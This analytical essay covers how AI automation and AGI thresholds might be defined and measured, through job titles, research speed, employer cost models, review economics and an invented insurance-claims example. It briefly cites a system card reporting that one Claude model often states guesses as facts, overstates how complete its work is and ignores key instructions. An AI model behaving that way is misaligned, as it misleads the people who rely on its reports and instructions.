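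In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. In April 2026 they changed the agreement again, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. OpenAI still describes its mission in terms of AGI, but the definition no longer has its main financial consequence.

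### Titles compared with measured speed

The best argument for job titles is that they cover work nobody thought to list. Recent Claude models have beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in daily use, Claude Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is or ignores key instructions. Few test designers would list admitting that you haven't checked something as a task, but employers expect it of any researcher. Job titles are also easy for board members and legislators to picture.

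Job titles are hard to compare between companies. An entry-level researcher at Anthropic may do work that another firm gives to senior staff, and people with the same title can do quite different work even within one organisation. A regulator who applied one company's title to the whole industry would therefore set a different threshold for each developer.

Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. OpenAI notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If AI does 60% of a junior researcher's old work and the remaining 40% expands to fill the week, the model can do none of the new job. A threshold that refers to the current job could therefore remain unmet, like one based on up-to-date wage weights. A policy can avoid this by defining the job as of a fixed date, as OpenAI did with 2024.

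Anthropic's CoBench test is another way to keep the definition of the job fixed. A model is given a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The 85% threshold is a judgement rather than a measured human score, and diagnosing faults is only part of a researcher's work. But the test gives outsiders something more definite to examine than a survey about a hypothetical colleague.

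Research speed is a more direct measure than job titles of the danger these policies are meant to prevent, because it doesn't matter whether the AI resembles an engineer if progress has doubled. It also corrects for misleading signs of automation, such as the share of code an AI writes. Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges into its production software, yet the company says its research is significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

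That speed is hard to measure. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 159.5, well inside that interval, so it takes several models to establish a change in the trend. The choice of measure also seems to matter, since efficiency and final scores on *TasteVal* grew at very different rates. Even a clear acceleration could come from more computing power or a larger staff. Anthropic redacts many of its leading indicators from its public reports, so outsiders can't check how it separates these causes.

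Anthropic also accepts that its indicators would be slow to reveal a very recent acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and the company took six months to confirm it, a year's worth of progress at the old rate would already have happened. Task success rates can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's task success rate doubled in seven months while people were still setting all the research priorities.

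## The employer's comparison, and one system judged by every baseline

Employers rarely need to know whether an AI system matches the median accountant or a mid-career engineer. They need to know whether using it costs less than what they would do otherwise. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, formalise this choice in a model that treats production as a set of tasks, some of which either people or machines can do. A firm gives task $i$ to machines when

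$$R < \frac{W}{\gamma(i)}$$

where $R$ is the cost of producing one unit by machine, $W$ is the wage and $\gamma(i)$ is the number of units a worker produces for that wage. A bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour and reconciles two accounts in that time costs $20 per account, so a machine that does it for $15 is cheaper. The model treats all units as equally good, so in practice an employer should count only acceptable ones.

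A task must also be technically possible to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo number the tasks so that people's advantage over machines grows with $i$. If $I$ is the last task that machines can do and $\tilde{I}$ is the last one that they do more cheaply, firms automate up to

$$I^* = \min(I, \tilde{I})$$

Most AI benchmarks measure something like $I$. When cost is the tighter limit, a model that can do more tasks doesn't lead to more automation unless it also does them more cheaply.

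The basic model has only one kind of worker, but a real employer can often choose between several. Suppose a senior accountant earns $60 an hour and completes three acceptable tax returns an hour, while a trainee earns $30 and completes two. The senior accountant costs $20 per return and the trainee $15, so an AI system has to cost less than $15 per return, even if the senior accountant's returns are better. The worker it would replace may be unlicensed and may not be typical of the occupation.

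Pay matters as much as skill in this comparison. A licence that raises wages without raising output makes AI look cheaper, even if the AI's work is no better. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that firms automate more than is good for society when wages exceed the value of workers' time elsewhere.

Tests of individual workers can also understate what a firm would lose by replacing them. In a theoretical example in *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give coders a score of 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both skills would be more than twice as competent as any of these workers alone, but less competent than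 the team. The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 at each skill but earn over three times as much in a firm as they would alone, because they help everyone else work together.

### Trying AI first

An employer doesn't have to choose between AI and a person in advance. Somebody can try the AI, review its work and do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let $c$ be the cost of the AI's attempt, $r$ the cost of the review, $h$ the cost of having a person do the task and $p$ the probability that the reviewer accepts the AI's work. Trying the AI costs $c + r$ every time, plus $h$ in the share $1-p$ of cases that fail. It saves money when

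$$c + r + (1-p)h < h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c + r < p\,h$$

If the AI costs $2, review costs $10 and a person costs $40, the break-even acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30%. Making the AI free would lower that only to 25%.

Patwardhan and colleagues used this rule to estimate savings on GDPval's gold tasks. An expert's work cost an average of $361 per task and a review cost $86, so a model would break even at an acceptance rate of about 24%. They used each model's win rate as its acceptance rate. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have raised costs by about 11%, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut them by about 15%. If an employer compared only the cost of GPT-5's attempt with that of the expert's work, GPT-5 would look 474 times cheaper.

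The win rate is a strict measure of whether work is acceptable. If about 82% of GPT-5's work was fit for use, as the grading of its losing deliverables suggested, the same formula would give a cost saving of 58%. Patwardhan and colleagues also assumed that the expert redoes rejected work from scratch, although many drafts need only a small repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) replaces both assumptions with upper and lower limits, and finds that experts using GPT-5 would be between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as experts working alone. The upper limit holds even if every draft is perfect, because somebody still spends 109 minutes reviewing each one.

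Retrying after a failure doesn't change the break-even rate if each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Another attempt costs $c+r$ and has a probability $p$ of saving $h$, so it saves money under the same condition as the first. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5's savings rise to about 39%, while GPT-4o's costs nearly double. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model that can't read a floor plan on the first attempt will probably fail on the second, and the employer will have paid for two reviews.

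### Errors that review misses

This rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic errors. Let $e$ be the share of AI attempts that contain a serious error and still pass review, $e_H$ the share of human work with such an error, and $L$ the average loss from one. Trying AI first now pays when

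$$c + r + e\,L < p\,(h + e_H L)$$

Suppose the reviewer misses an error in 2% of the AI's attempts, and each missed error costs $500. This adds an average of $10 per task. If people never made such errors, the break-even acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 55%. If each error cost more than $1,400, trying the AI would never save money, however good the rest of its work was. If 1% of people's work also had a $500 error, the break-even rate with $500 AI errors would be 49%.

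Lijo suggests reporting how much time a missed error would have to take up later to cancel the time saved. In an experiment he re-analyses, management consultants worked on a problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in it finished in 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 minutes for those without it, but only 60.0% of their answers were right, against 84.5%. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the extra 24.5 percentage points of wrong answers gives 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer later in less than 47 minutes, which is hard to believe for most advice that clients act on.

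The number of missed errors also depends on how long people spend checking. In Lijo's model, $V$ minutes of checking find an existing error with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. If a missed error costs $L$ minutes and fixing one takes $F$, a person should keep checking until another minute saves less than a minute. When a share $q$ of drafts contain an error, that point and the share of drafts with a missed error are

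$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q\,(L-F)}{\kappa}, \qquad e = \frac{\kappa}{L-F}$$

With $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $L$ at 600 and $F$ at 10, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain errors, and less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model therefore saves time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain errors. Below that rate, checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate was below 0.85%, an employer would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

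These results depend on reviewers knowing the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they don't by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial figures in AI drafts, 30% of which contained an error. The model caught every error when he told it the true rate, but 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure when he told it that only 3% contained errors. The test used only 40 drafts and one AI reviewer, and human reviewers might respond differently.

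Reviewers may also check too little when they don't bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a $500 error. Using the AI without review then costs the firm an average of $52 per task, more than the $40 it pays for human work. An employee who bears only a tenth of each loss would count the cost as $7. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) that such employees can rationally hand over too much work, and that a slight difference in skill at finding errors can determine whether someone checks the AI's work at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as the cost of AI work falls faster than the cost of verifying it.

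### How much AI work is good enough

Estimating $p$ requires evidence about acceptable work, and the broadest comes from FutureTech, a research group at MIT. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of responses by 41 language models to examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know that AI had written the responses. They scored each response from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better.

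Applying the invented costs of $2, $10 and $40 to these results shows how much the required quality matters to an employer:

| Required quality | Share of responses that met it | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | $28.00 |
| Average worker | 49.7% | $32.12 |
| Better than an average worker | 27.0% | $41.20 |

An employer who would accept minimally sufficient work saves $12 per task. One who insists on better-than-average work loses $1.20.

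The raters put the minimum close to the average worker's standard, since only about 10% of responses fell between the two. However, they judged "average" from memory, with no human work for comparison. Only one person rated each response, which makes individual scores noisy, but the noise should largely cancel out in an average of 60,000 scores.

The tasks may make the models look more capable than they are. AI wrote the examples, and each had to include all the necessary information and be answerable in text of up to 700 words. Raters estimated that a typical task would take a person 2.75 hours and that a tenth of the tasks would take 25 hours or more. A 700-word answer probably replaces only part of the work in a 25-hour task. This may be one reason success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task time, a much slower decline than METR found in software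 engineering. Mertens and colleagues also left out tasks where they expected AI to reduce the time needed by less than 10%.

The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so the 60% figure averages systems that are now old. The best models' success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the best models would produce minimally sufficient work 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. The projection also applies only to self-contained tasks with written answers.

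### Five tasks and one AI system

An invented example shows how all these standards can give different results for the same AI system. In this example, half the people who handle insurance claims hold a licence. The table gives the AI's quality on each task, $x$, in standard deviations from the average worker, and its chance of beating a randomly chosen worker, which is $\Phi(x)$ if workers' quality follows a bell curve.

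| Task | Share of wages | AI's score | Chance of beating a random worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing written claims | 40% | +1.0 | 84% |
| Writing to customers | 25% | +0.6 | 73% |
| Interpreting policies | 15% | 0 | 50% |
| Spotting fraud | 12% | −0.5 | 31% |
| Negotiating settlements | 8% | −2.0 | 2% |

In this example, the licence makes little difference, as the evidence on teachers and emergency clinicians suggests is possible. The median licensed worker is at +0.1 and the median unlicensed worker is at −0.1. The employer will accept anything at or above −1.0.

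| Standard | Required score | Tasks passed | Share of wages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of workers | +1.28 | 0 | 0% |
| Median licensed worker | +0.1 | 2 | 65% |
| Median unlicensed worker | −0.1 | 3 | 80% |
| Minimum acceptable quality | −1.0 | 4 | 92% |

The AI's average win rate against a random worker is 48% if every task counts equally and 63% if tasks are weighted by wages, so it would pass a 50% threshold only with wage weighting.

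The required quality affects the result most in this example. Lowering it from the top tenth of workers to the employer's minimum raises the wage share of the tasks the AI passes from 0% to 92%. Weighting by wages has the next largest effect. Against the median licensed worker, the AI passes 40% of the tasks, but those tasks account for 65% of wages. Leaving out negotiation would raise the wage share against the employer's minimum from 92% to 100%.

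Switching between the licensed and unlicensed medians changes the result by 15 percentage points, all of it from interpreting policies, where the AI happens to score between them. If it scored +0.2 on that task, the licence would make no difference. In general, if $d$ is the gap between the groups and they are equally far from the average, switching changes the share of wages passed by

$$\Delta V = \sum_{i:\; -d/2 \,\le\, x_i \,<\, d/2} w_i$$

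where $x_i$ is the AI's score on task $i$ and $w_i$ is the task's share of wages. A small gap usually catches few tasks, but it can still decide the verdict. With a threshold of 70%, the AI would fail against licensed workers and pass against unlicensed ones.

None of these percentages is the share of wages the employer would save. Suppose that, for every task, an AI attempt costs 5% of what a person costs and a review costs 25%, as in the $2, $10 and $40 example. Suppose also that the scores of the AI's attempts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The employer would then accept about 98% of the AI's claims assessments, but only 69% of its fraud checks and 16% of its negotiations. If the employer tried the AI first on everything except negotiation, total costs would fall by 56% of the wage bill, although the AI passes tasks worth 92% of it. If missed errors cost another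 25% of what a person costs on each task, the saving would fall to 33%.

In the same example, the choice between licensed and unlicensed workers as the baseline matters more when the licence gap is large. With the median licensed worker at +0.8, the median unlicensed worker at −0.8, and the same spread within each group as before, the AI passes only one task against licensed workers, worth 40% of wages, but four against unlicensed workers, worth 92%. The choice between the two groups now changes the result by 52 percentage points instead of 15, more than the choice of weights does. The AI still passes no tasks against the top tenth of all workers, whose cut-off rises to about +1.67.

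The win rate against a random worker hardly changes, falling from 48% to 47% unweighted and from 63% to 60% with wage weights. A random worker may be licensed or unlicensed, so the AI's better results against unlicensed workers offset its worse results against licensed ones. An evaluator who saw only these averages could miss the licence's effect.

The result against minimum acceptable quality stays at 92% because the employer's minimum doesn't depend on who usually does the work. But a licence predicts much better who will meet that minimum when the gap is large. With the small gap, about 14% of licensed workers and 18% of unlicensed workers are below −1.0 on any given task. With the large gap, the figures are 4% and 42%, so an employer who can't inspect people's work would have good reason to insist on a licence.
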